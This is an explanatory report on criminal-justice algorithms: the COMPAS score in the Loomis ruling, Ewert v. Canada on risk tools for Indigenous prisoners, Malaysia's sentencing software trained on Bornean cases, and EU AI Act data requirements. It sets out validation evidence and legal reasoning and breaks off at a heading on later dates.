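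Record systems differ too. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in four Utah counties where the software could not score arrestees if it could not read their records from other states. People who had moved between states were therefore more likely to be missing from the data.

Plea bargaining changes the record of what someone did. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, in which he denied taking part. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, although the judge could still consider them at sentencing. A dataset of convictions would therefore list only two driving offences for Loomis, without the connection to a shooting that a dataset of charges would show.

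### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

Before sentencing, Loomis's judge received a report with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool sold by the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to give scores from 1 to 10 for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, explains that these scores are ranks within a comparison group, so a 10 puts someone in the top tenth of that group. Scores of 8 to 10 usually count as high, though jurisdictions can set different cutoffs. The company keeps secret the weights it uses to calculate the scores.

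Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, and imposed six years of confinement followed by supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, for three reasons. He could not check its accuracy because the formula was secret. The score described groups, whereas he was entitled to an individual sentence, and it took his sex into account. His expert witness, David Thompson, said that a judge could not tell whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

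The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, that a judge could use other evidence to fit the sentence to the individual, and that accounting for sex made the score more accurate. But the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that the ruling allows judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it.

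The court also required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. It has to tell the judge that:

- the formula is secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin
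- its developers did not design it for sentencing

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the score.

### Wisconsin norms without a full validation

One part of the warning was already out of date. In *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), the Wisconsin Department of Corrections announced that new assessments would use Wisconsin comparison groups from 25 January 2016, almost six months before the ruling. The main group contained 76,776 assessments. The "national" sample it replaced came from six states: New York, Virginia, Wyoming, Michigan, Massachusetts and California.

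Adopting new norms does not validate the risk labels. Suppose a man's answers put him above 75% of the old sample but only 65% of Wisconsin offenders. Under the new norms, his score falls from 8 to 7 and his label from high to medium, although nothing about him has changed. Validating the labels requires counting how many people in each category reoffend.

It is unclear whether Wisconsin ever published the study the court had in mind. In a University of Chicago student thesis, *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) used the state's corrections data and found that COMPAS identified risk validly at a general level, but she still called for rigorous external validation.

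Results from other states are mixed. The *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, by the state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, reported an AUC of 0.71 for people on probation. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court, a 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study reported an AUC of 0.70 for reoffending in general and a lower figure for violence. Wang and colleagues later found 0.63 in Broward. These studies covered people on probation, in prison and awaiting trial, so the differences in results may have little to do with the states. Severson's 2026 draft covers 40,170 jail stays in New Mexico, but it tests whether COMPAS predicts misconduct in jail, not reoffending.

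### Whether a warning helps a judge

The case for a warning rather than a ban is that judges must estimate risk with or without a score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about decisions based on intuition, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which statistical tools predicted better than people did. A ban until each state finished its own study would leave judges with only intuition. With a warning, judges can still use the score but are responsible for weighing it. The court also said that the warning's wording should change as new research appears.

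The main objection is that the warning doesn't give the size or direction of the error. If Broward judges used the Kentucky model and Kentucky judges used the Broward one, both would read the same warning that nobody had validated the tool locally. But if the defendants otherwise looked alike, the predicted percentages would be less than half the recorded rate in Broward and more than double it in Kentucky. Broward judges should therefore revise the risk upwards, and Kentucky judges should revise it downwards.

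The justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. She noted that the court had nevertheless refused a brief from Northpointe, although it "needed all the help it could get." She wanted judges to assess a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, but a trial judge with no local study would have little evidence to use.

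There is no good evidence that warnings change sentences. Loomis's report already cautioned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone went to prison, but the judge still cited them when he ruled out probation. The higher court concluded, largely from the judge's own later account, that he had given them little or no weight. Loudermilk Bhatia found that COMPAS risk levels may not correspond to sentence lengths in Wisconsin, which would be equally consistent with judges heeding the warning and with judges never having paid much attention to the scores. The Utah trial tested the effect of giving judges PSA scores, and researchers could test a warning in a similar way by attaching it to a random half of the reports.

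Multnomah County in Oregon went further than a warning by keeping the PSA's violence flag out of the reports that judges see while it collected data to test the flag. It did so because, as Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain in *Evidence to Move Forward*, places using the PSA have consistently found that the flag is unreliable and labels too many people as dangerous. The county still calculated the flag, using a local definition of violent crime. In *Ewert v. Canada*, Canada's Supreme Court demanded research instead of a warning.

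## Ewert v. Canada: risk tools and Indigenous prisoners

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada made the prison service responsible for testing its risk tools, whereas the Wisconsin court had only required a warning about an unvalidated score. Seven of the nine judges held that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken the law by relying on five tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. They did not find that the tools were inaccurate. Research suggests that most such tools predict reoffending among Indigenous people, but often less well than among white people.

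### The tools and their effect on Ewert

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's three broad groups of Indigenous peoples, along with First Nations and Inuit. He is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, and by 2018 he had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. He challenged the use of:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which measures psychopathic personality but which assessors also use to judge the risk of reoffending
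- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which estimate the risk of violent reoffending
- the Static-99, which estimates the risk of sexual and violent reoffending
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending in connection with treatment.

Developers had built and tested all five tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. The PCL-R score is the most heavily weighted item in both appraisal guides, so an error in that score also affects the guides' results.

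The Federal Court (2015), which tried the case, examined Ewert's PCL-R results closely. Factor 1, one half of the checklist, covers personality traits such as superficial charm, and Factor 2 covers behaviour such as juvenile delinquency. In two assessments in the 1990s, Ewert was in the 100th and 98th percentiles on Factor 1 but only the 51st and 61st on Factor 2. His behaviour was about average for a prisoner, but the psychologists' view of his personality put him above the cut-off for psychopathy. The court had before it only one study of the checklist on Indigenous prisoners, from 2013, which found that Factor 1 did not predict their reoffending.

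Officials used these scores in decisions about Ewert for two decades. To reach minimum security, a prisoner needs low ratings for escape risk, adjustment to prison and risk to the public. Ewert's public risk rating never fell below medium, and the psychological assessments behind it relied partly on the scores. In the only report the service prepared for his parole, the author cited his PCL-R scores in concluding that he was an undue risk to society. Ewert waived every parole hearing, partly because he expected to lose. Officials also relied on the scores when they refused at least three of his requests for escorted absences.

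The trial judge distrusted much of Ewert's testimony and accepted that Ewert's own conduct had sometimes counted against him, but still found that the scores had contributed to these decisions.

### The duty to check

Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for the majority, held that this duty covers a finding that a man is likely to reoffend, because the law applies to "any information" about him. He rejected the government's argument that the duty covers only record-keeping, such as copying a score correctly into a file. The government had also defended the tools as more objective than a psychologist's opinion, which Wagner thought was all the more reason to expect the service to check them.

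The service had known of the concern since Ewert first complained in 2000. In 2005 it told him that it was reviewing its tools, and courts dismissed an earlier case of his in 2007 and 2008 partly because that review was under way. At the 2015 trial, there was no evidence that the service had finished the review. Its former head of research testified that such research was feasible. The service had already stopped using one of its own reoffending scales on Indigenous prisoners because of concerns about cultural bias.

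The courts disagreed mainly over what a prisoner has to prove. The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he only had to show that the Correctional Service of Canada had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice meant showing some reason to doubt the tools. To meet the appeal court's test, a prisoner would have needed a study comparing many Indigenous prisoners' scores with their later offences, so the service could have protected itself from challenge by never doing that research.

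The court ruled that if the service wants to keep using the five tools, it must study whether their accuracy varies between cultures, and by how much. Depending on the results, it may have to change how it uses them or stop using them on Indigenous prisoners. The court did not ban the tools, overturn any decision about Ewert or restore the trial judge's injunction. The plain-language summary by court staff, *Ewert v. Canada (Correctional Service)* (2018), goes further than the judgment by saying that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates.

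### The failed constitutional claims and the dissent

Ewert also argued that the service had violated two rights in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. All nine judges rejected both claims.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed largely because of the same lack of research that had won him his claim under the prison law. The first relied on the right to life, liberty and security of the person. His main argument required him to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. His expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought that cultural bias was likely but could not say whether it was slight or severe. Hart's evidence was not enough, because a tool of uncertain accuracy may still predict something. Ewert also asked the court to recognise a new constitutional principle that the state must obey the law, but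 he gave no detailed argument for it. The equality claim failed because nobody had shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk or led to harsher treatment.

Justice Malcolm Rowe, joined by Justice Suzanne Côté, dissented on the prison law. He read "information" as facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal record and behaviour in prison. In his view, a prisoner who objects to the service's methods should ask a court to review a particular decision. He also asked how valid a tool must be to count as accurate, and whether the service would have to test it separately on Métis people, on women or on people living on reserves.

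The majority did not answer these questions, which are hard. *What We Know and Don't Know About Risk Assessment with Offenders* counts about 617 First Nations communities in Canada, representing 50 nations. Ewert is difficult to classify because a white family adopted him at about six months old and he grew up in a suburb. But the service had not tested the five tools on any Indigenous group, so the majority could find a breach without deciding how finely to divide Indigenous people into groups.

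### Accuracy for Indigenous and white people

The broadest evidence comes from *Too risky to use, or too risky not to* (2024), a meta-analysis of 91 studies and 22 tools, with 59,693 Indigenous people and 237,729 others. Most of the tools predicted reoffending moderately well, but their accuracy often differed significantly between the two groups, especially when they relied on fixed facts such as criminal history.

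In *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, Lee, Hanson and Blais tested the Static-99R, a version of one of Ewert's five tools, the Static-99, with new weights for age. They also tested a related tool, the Static-2002R. Their data covered 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual offences, from five Canadian samples. The table gives AUCs for sexual reoffending, with 95% confidence intervals.

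| Tool and follow-up | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Static-99R, 5 years | 0.61 (0.55–0.67) | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) |
| Static-99R, 10 years | 0.66 (0.60–0.72) | 0.72 (0.68–0.76) |
| Static-2002R, 5 years | 0.56 (0.45–0.67) | 0.69 (0.64–0.75) |
| Static-2002R, 10 years | 0.61 (0.49–0.74) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |

The results for Indigenous men do not show that the Static-2002R predicts reoffending better than chance, and Lee and colleagues advise against using it for this group. The results are based on few people, with only 35 reoffenders in the five-year test.

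They conclude that the Static-99R is about equally accurate for Indigenous and white men, but this overstates how similar the five-year results are. Judging by the confidence intervals, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the five-year one only about one or two times in 100. They base their conclusion on a different comparison, in which each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.21 for Indigenous men and 1.36 for white men. That difference was not statistically significant.

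The calibration results are different. The next table shows the five-year risk at four Static-99R scores, calculated from the study's regression formulas. The second column uses the developers' norms for high-risk groups, which suit these samples.

| Score | Developers' norms | Indigenous men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 10% | 6% |
| 4 | 17% | 14% | 10% |
| 6 | 26% | 20% | 17% |
| 8 | 36% | 26% | 28% |

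Ewert feared that the tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk. At a score of 2, the norms are nearly right for Indigenous men and almost twice as high as they should be for white men. At high scores they look too high for both groups, although the formula for Indigenous men did not differ significantly from the norms. The clearer problem is that the score is worse at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk Indigenous men. Between scores of 2 and 8, the risk rises almost fivefold for white men but only about 2.6-fold for Indigenous men, so a parole board can infer less from an Indigenous man's high score.

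Such a difference matters for some decisions but not others. Lee and colleagues imagine a score that corresponds to a 30% risk for a white prisoner and a 20% risk for an Indigenous one. A board that refuses parole to anyone above 5% would refuse both, but a board with a limit of 25% should refuse only the white prisoner.

Results for other tools also vary. Ahmed (2023), in *Validating the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment-Version 2 (SARA-V2) Guide with Indigenous men*, found a pattern of lower accuracy for Indigenous men in British Columbia. A youth violence tool did better, with risk ratings that predicted violence among Indigenous and white girls and boys with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.76, according to Palo Alto University's *How may colonialism factor into Indigenous youth risk for violence*.

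### Possible reasons for the difference

Some predictors seem to work less well for Indigenous men than for white men. In the Static-99R study, age at release had an AUC of 0.62 for white men but 0.51, close to chance, for Indigenous men. The tool gives younger men more points, and the Indigenous men were about four years younger on average, so some of them received points that had little relation to their risk. Past sexual offences without physical contact, such as exhibitionism, predicted slightly less reoffending among Indigenous men. General criminal history predicted reoffending about equally well in both groups.

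Case mix probably also explains part of the gap, since Indigenous men's scores varied less in all five samples. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, this narrower spread accounts for about a third of the five-year gap.

The base rate also differed. Within five years, 16.2% of Indigenous men and 11.9% of white men reoffended. This gap could explain differences in calibration but not in the AUC. Lee and colleagues describe poverty, childhood abuse and the effects of colonial policy as causes of higher crime rates, and the Static-99R measures none of these directly.

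Policing is the hardest explanation to test. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that police are more likely to arrest Indigenous people. If extra arrests inflate both scores and recorded reoffending, a tool could appear well calibrated while overestimating how often Indigenous men actually offend. Researchers would need a measure of reoffending that does not depend on police records to detect this error.

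### A minority in national data

Indigenous people make up about 4% of Canadian adults but more than 20% of people in custody or under supervision. Suppose developers follow 2,000 released prisoners, 400 of them Indigenous, and the two groups reoffend at the five-year rates above. The data would include about 190 reoffenders among the 1,600 non-Indigenous people but only about 65 among the Indigenous people. The usual rule of thumb is that checking a tool requires at least 100 reoffenders. A representative national sample could therefore be too small to check a tool for Indigenous people even if it is large enough for the majority. Even the five samples that Lee and colleagues combined included only 97 Indigenous reoffenders in the five-year test.

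An AUC for the whole sample would mostly reflect non-Indigenous prisoners, so it could be high even if the tool worked badly for Indigenous prisoners. A tool built on Canadian data can therefore be as untested on Indigenous prisoners as one from abroad. Developers can avoid this by including more Indigenous people than their share of the population and reporting the results for them separately.

### Research since the ruling

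The Correctional Service of Canada has studied two of its own instruments. *Revalidation of the custody rating scale for Indigenous men offenders*, by McKendy, Woodard and Keown, examines a scale that helps to set a prisoner's first security level. *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023) examines an index of 38 facts about criminal history, which staff use to assign men to programmes. Both instruments affect many prisoners, but neither is among the five that Ewert challenged, so these studies do not meet the court's condition for continuing to use those five.

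Public Safety Canada, the federal department responsible for prisons, concludes in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* that there is now enough evidence to justify using the Static-99R on Indigenous people, but not the Static-2002R. This conclusion is based on the study by Lee and colleagues. One co-author, Karl Hanson, helped develop both tools but receives no royalties from them. All the men in the study were already classed as high-risk or high-need, and most of the Indigenous men came from the Prairies, so the results may not apply to lower-risk men or to other regions.

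BC Corrections, British Columbia's provincial service, reviewed its risk tools more systematically. In 2021, it began giving them letter grades for how well they predict reoffending among Indigenous people. Its general tool did well, but there was too little research on its tools for partner violence and sexual offences.

None of this work produced a tool designed with Indigenous communities. In January 2024, the Yellowhead Institute, a First Nations-led research centre, wrote that no tool then in use had been developed in a culturally responsive way. Lee and colleagues suggest testing new predictors, such as the loss of a native language or the effects of residential schools, where governments and churches sought to erase Indigenous cultures. These predictors might make the tools more accurate, but they could also raise a man's risk score because of harm the state did to his family.

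Better tools may not reduce the inequality that worried the court. Wagner wrote that Indigenous prisoners were more likely to be in higher security and served more of their sentences before first release, citing reports from 2012 to 2016 by Canada's auditor general and prison ombudsman. In the Static-99R study, Indigenous men had higher average scores and higher recorded reoffending than white men. Even a tool that predicted recorded reoffending perfectly would therefore place a larger share of Indigenous men than of white men in the high-risk groups.

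## Malaysia's sentencing software, trained on cases from Sabah and Sarawak

Malaysia, an upper-middle-income country, built its own court software instead of importing a tool. Since February 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on the island of Borneo, have used a program that recommends sentences based on what local judges gave in earlier cases. In July 2021, courts in Peninsular Malaysia, where most Malaysians live, also began to use such software, but its recommendations were still based on the cases from Sabah and Sarawak.

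The Malaysian program estimates what sentence a judge would give, whereas the tools that Loomis and Ewert challenged estimate how a person will behave. A court that adopts the program from another region therefore also adopts that region's idea of a proper punishment.

### Five years of past sentences

The judiciary developed the program with Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government. This was possible because Malaysian courts had begun moving their case files to an electronic system in 2009, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* (2026). The courts' AI committee told Mohd Nizam, for the law dissertation *Seeing Eye to AI* (2021), that the work took about six months. The program was later named AiCOS, for AI in Court Sentencing.

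The software began with two offences, drug possession under the Dangerous Drugs Act and rape under the Penal Code, according to The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020). Sanghvi, See and colleagues explain in *Digitalisation of Judiciary in Malaysia* (2022) that these offences had the richest data. But in August 2021 the committee told Mohd Nizam that only drug possession was available.

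The training data covered cases from 2014 to 2019. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, studied the program in 2020 and considered five years of data somewhat limited. The courts do not seem to have published the number of cases, which matters more than the number of years. A model can learn the usual sentence for a common kind of defendant from a few dozen cases, but it has little data on unusual defendants.

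For a drug offence, the magistrate enters the defendant's age, occupation, marital status, nationality and criminal record, and the quantity of the drug. Sanghvi and colleagues also list gender and "past acquittals", probably meaning past convictions, since an acquittal should not affect a sentence. The courts chose the factors that lawyers most often raise for the offence, so the form may have no field for a less common reason for leniency, such as a sick child at home. In rape cases, the program accepts only "yes" or "no" for whether the victim suffered psychological distress, although distress varies greatly in severity.

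Sarawak Information Systems removed race from the inputs to reduce bias, but this did not correct any bias in the sentences the program learned from. If judges had punished one ethnic group more harshly, and members of that group more often had certain jobs or a foreign nationality, the program could still learn part of the difference from the job and nationality inputs. Nobody has published the comparison of sentences that would show whether this happened.

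### Accuracy when the outcome is a judge's decision

The Malaysian program predicts a legal decision, while a reoffending tool is meant to predict something a person does. Legal definitions still affect what counts as reoffending, as the tests of OxRec showed. Mohd Nizam takes her account of sentencing models from the legal scholar Vincent Chiao, who wants them to predict what a typical judge in the same jurisdiction would consider proportionate. The model finds which combinations of inputs went with which sentences, and does not weigh harm, blame or deterrence.

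Researchers can check a reoffending tool's predictions against what people later do, but they can compare a recommended sentence only with other sentences. Mohd Nizam therefore counts a recommendation as accurate if it resembles what human judges would give. By that standard, a model trained on overly harsh sentences is accurate when it recommends similarly harsh ones.

Disagreement among judges also limits how accurate a model can be. If one judge would give eight months and another twelve on the same facts, any single recommendation will be off by at least two months on average. The program was meant to reduce this disagreement, so when a judge departs from its recommendation, it is hard to tell whether the model made an error or the judge's sentence is inconsistent with what other judges would give.

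Chiao supports these models because judges often don't know what sentences their colleagues have given in similar cases. A shared reference point should bring their sentences closer together, and a judge with an unusual case can still depart from it and explain why. This is plausible, but sentences would move toward the past average even if that average was unfair. Mohd Nizam justifies her own proposal for New Zealand mainly by efficiency, partly because more uniform sentences may take less account of individual circumstances.

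### The first hearing and later departures

The program was first used at a hearing on 19 February 2020, before Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah. She sentenced an unemployed man of 26 to nine months in prison for a drug offence, as the program had recommended, according to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*. In the second case, *Denis v Public Prosecutor*, the defendant had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The program recommended ten months, but the magistrate gave him twelve to deter others. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why.

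New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020) reported that Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer, objected at the hearing. He later told Chandran that he considered the program unconstitutional because the Criminal Procedure Code does not provide for it, and that software cannot use discretion to weigh mitigating factors. The judiciary responded that judges keep their discretion. A month before the hearing, David Wong, then Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, had said that the program would act only as a guideline and did not breach the rule of law. The twelve-month sentence supports his claim that the program was only a guideline, since the magistrate departed from its recommendation.

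Wong also promised to disclose the algorithm, according to The Sun's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*. But by August 2021 the model was confidential, and the courts told Mohd Nizam that they planned to own a future version so that defendants could see how it worked. Until they own one, a Malaysian defendant, much like Loomis, can check the facts entered but not how much each one counts.

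In a 2025 case, a man in Sandakan, also in Sabah, had 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, seven times as much as the defendant in *Denis*, and the program again recommended ten months. Other facts may have differed, but without the program's weights neither man could find out how much the quantity had affected his recommendation. The man in Sandakan argued on appeal that the recommended sentence was excessive. The High Court upheld it because the magistrate had considered the relevant factors, but that did not establish whether the program's recommendation reflected them.

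The Khazanah Research Institute found that judges followed the recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed from the program's first year. In the other cases, some judges gave a shorter sentence because of mitigating factors, and some gave a longer one because they thought the recommended sentence was too weak a deterrent. But the figure does not measure the program's influence on sentencing. A magistrate who would have given eighteen months might see a recommendation of ten and settle on twelve, which would count as a departure even though the recommendation had reduced the sentence by a third.

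Ismail worries most about inexperienced magistrates, who may accept the software's recommendations without question. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran. The Khazanah study could test this by comparing how often magistrates with different years of service depart from the recommendations, but Chandran reports no such comparison.

### One offence in two regions

Suppose judges in two regions apply the same drug law differently. In region A, they usually give six months for possession, plus two months for each earlier conviction. In region B, they usually give ten months, plus five for each. Developers train a model on 900 cases from region A, and courts in both regions use it. The developers later add 100 cases from region B, with defendants whose records are similar to those in region A, but they don't include the region as an input to the model.

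| Defendant | Usual sentence in A | Usual sentence in B | Recommended in both regions, trained on A | Recommended in both regions, trained on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier convictions | 6 months | 10 months | 6 months | 6.4 months |
| Two earlier convictions | 10 months | 20 months | 10 months | 11 months |

In region A, the first model matches local practice exactly. In region B, it recommends half the usual sentence for someone with two earlier convictions. If developers had trained it only on cases from region B, it would have recommended 20 months in region A, twice what a local judge would give. The law is the same in both regions, so checking the statute would not reveal the problem.

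Adding a few cases from region B hardly helps, because the larger region dominates the average. The developers could also enter the region as a predictor. The model would then learn both regions' sentencing patterns, but a person's sentence would still depend on where the police caught him. A tool that predicts reoffending should fit local rates as closely as possible. For a sentencing model, parliament or the appeal courts should first decide whether sentences should differ between regions.

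If nobody decides the question, use of the software may gradually settle it. Suppose judges in region B follow the first model in a third of cases, as the Bornean judges did, and otherwise sentence as before. Their average sentence for a first offence would fall from 10 months to about 8.7. A model retrained on those sentences would learn the lower figure as local practice, although it partly reflects sentencing in region A.

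### The extension to Peninsular Malaysia

On 23 July 2021, lower courts in Kuala Lumpur and nearby Shah Alam began using AI sentencing guidelines for 20 common offences. Eight were under the Penal Code, eight under the Road Transport Act and four under the Dangerous Drugs Act. The Federal Court's registry planned to add 30 more from August, and the remaining offences in the courts' electronic records between January and April 2022.

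The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice says the software's recommendations in the peninsula are based on comparable cases decided in Sabah and Sarawak. It mentions no cases from the peninsula, and the courts do not seem to have announced that they added any. It is also unclear where the data for the new offences came from. Courts in the peninsula started using the software for 20 offences when, according to the Bornean committee, the program in Sabah and Sarawak handled one. For assault or traffic offences, the developers must therefore have used records from courts that had never used the program for those offences.

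In one Kuala Lumpur case from 2021, the program recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for causing hurt, and the magistrate imposed 1,800. Courts in Kuala Lumpur may punish assault more severely than those in Sabah and Sarawak, but it is just as plausible that this assault was unusual. Comparing recommendations with actual sentences in a few hundred Kuala Lumpur cases would show whether the difference is systematic.

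Lawyers in the peninsula complained mainly about the lack of consultation. The Bar Council, which represents them, said it had never received the guideline, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysian Bar troubled over judges using AI for sentencing* (2021). Sanghvi and colleagues contrast this with Borneo, where the courts had consulted lawyers regularly. Local lawyers would have been well placed to notice a recommendation out of line with local practice. One local lawyer, Kitson Foong, feared that harsh recommendations would lead defendants to contest charges instead of pleading guilty, taking up more court time. Lenient ones could have the opposite effect.

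Supporters replied that the program only shows the court the trend in sentencing, as prosecutors already do. This is a fair answer to the fear that software will replace judges. But the comparison with prosecutors is imperfect, because a prosecutor in Kuala Lumpur who cited only cases from Borneo would have to name them, and the defence could respond with local ones.

The extension has gone more slowly than planned. In April 2022, when the last phase was due to end, a spokesperson for the Chief Justice told Chandran that the use of AI was "still in the trial stage". Three years later, the University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) reported that the tools were being introduced gradually across the peninsula. The Oxford Institute's survey, current to July 2026, listed the program's scope as nationwide but found few reported cases that mention it. At that time, Malaysia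 had no specific rules on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for the judges who use it. The government expected to introduce a general AI bill in the second half of 2026, but its published plans did not mention criminal procedure.

### Tests the courts could run

The program has been in use for more than six years, but neither the courts nor the developer appears to have published a test of its accuracy, in Borneo or in the peninsula. There also seems to be no study of whether sentences have become more consistent. Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal, a former Federal Court judge, cited the Sabah program in a 2025 speech and called for any AI that affects individual rights to be rigorously tested before courts use it, according to The Sun's *AI must remain assistive tool not decision maker says former judge*.

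The courts could do much of this with existing records. For Borneo, they could hide a random fifth of the 2014–2019 cases, retrain the program on the rest and compare its recommendations with the hidden sentences. For the peninsula, they could run the existing program on cases from before July 2021, since recommendations may have influenced later sentences. If its recommendations for an offence were mostly too harsh or mostly too lenient, that would mean the two regions punish the offence differently. The courts should also run the same tests on a simple table of typical sentences by offence and drug weight. If the table did as well as the secret program, they could publish the table and stop using the program.

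The courts could test whether the program makes sentences more consistent by showing its recommendation in a random half of cases and comparing how widely sentences vary in each half. They would also need to compare the average sentence in each half, because judges could become more consistent by sentencing everyone more harshly.

The same Bornean courts have a more transparent tool for wildlife crimes, a calculator called WILDCAL that works from written sentencing guidelines. According to Newswav's *Mobile court for kids a milestone*, the courts credit the guidelines with making fines more consistent and planned to review them in 2026 with the conservation group WWF-Malaysia. Another region that adopted WILDCAL would also adopt its standard of punishment, but judges and lawyers there could read the guidelines first and change the parts they disagreed with. The courts intend to add AI to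 the calculator once they finish collecting data at the end of 2026. If the new version is trained on past sentences, its recommendations may move away from the agreed guidelines and closer to those sentences.

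## What European and US rules require of the data

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, will require developers of high-risk systems to use data that suit the place where the systems will be used. The Act does not define how closely the data must match that place, and the requirement will not apply to reoffending tools until December 2027 or to medical devices until August 2028. Under US device law, regulators mainly check whether clinical evidence from abroad holds for American patients. Many other countries accept European or American approval, so their patients may be treated with devices that nobody has assessed for use there. Malaysia has no specific rules on the data behind its sentencing software.

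### Article 10 and the setting of use

The Act's data requirements apply mainly to the provider, the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market. In *Ewert v. Canada*, by contrast, the prison service that used the tools had the duty to check them.

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text, which requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. ("Validation" here means adjusting a model during development, not external validation.) The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these standards.

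Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, but only as far as the intended purpose requires. The Act does not define the four adjectives, but most of the differences that caused problems in earlier cases would plausibly fit one of them. Malaria is common in Jinja and almost absent in Kiambu (geographical). An infectious-disease ward differs from an English emergency department (contextual). People in Kilifi and Ifakara may describe seizures differently (behavioural), and a handheld camera works differently from a hospital one (functional).

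Providers must also record where the data came from, state what they assume the data measure, look for harmful biases and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. For systems built without training a model, these rules cover only the test data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 42*, Article 42(1) presumes that a system "trained and tested on data reflecting" its intended setting complies with Article 10(4). This is of limited help to providers because the condition nearly repeats the requirement, and the presumption does not cover the separate duty to use sufficiently representative data. The Commission's summary on the same page uses a looser condition, data "relevant to their intended use", but has no legal force.

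### Which systems the Act covers

Under Article 6, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and a private certifier called a notified body carries it out.

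A separate list, Annex III, covers stand-alone uses, including emergency patient triage and public decisions on who may receive a health service. The European Commission's example of the second use is a system that invites people to mammograms and also decides whether they are eligible. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care generally falls outside that entry.

Annex III also covers tools that predict reoffending. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* lists examples from police custody, probation, prisons and criminal courts, and includes tools whose scores are only one factor in a human decision. Software that only checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field is exempt. A program like Malaysia's would probably also be high-risk, under the entry for systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case.

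Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. A police force could not, for example, score every resident of a district on age, income and nationality to find future burglars. A probation service's score for a convicted burglar can fall outside the ban, because the conviction is a verifiable fact linked to a crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that tools outside the ban are high-risk, and that the Commission's guidelines require such facts to carry real weight, so a provider could not escape the ban by adding a token one.

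The Act may not cover older scoring formulas. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some systems based on long-established methods, such as logistic regression, but do not draw a clear line. OxRec is a fixed formula from a similar method. If it falls outside the definition, the Act's data rules do not apply to one of the few reoffending tools whose errors researchers have measured in other countries.

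### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

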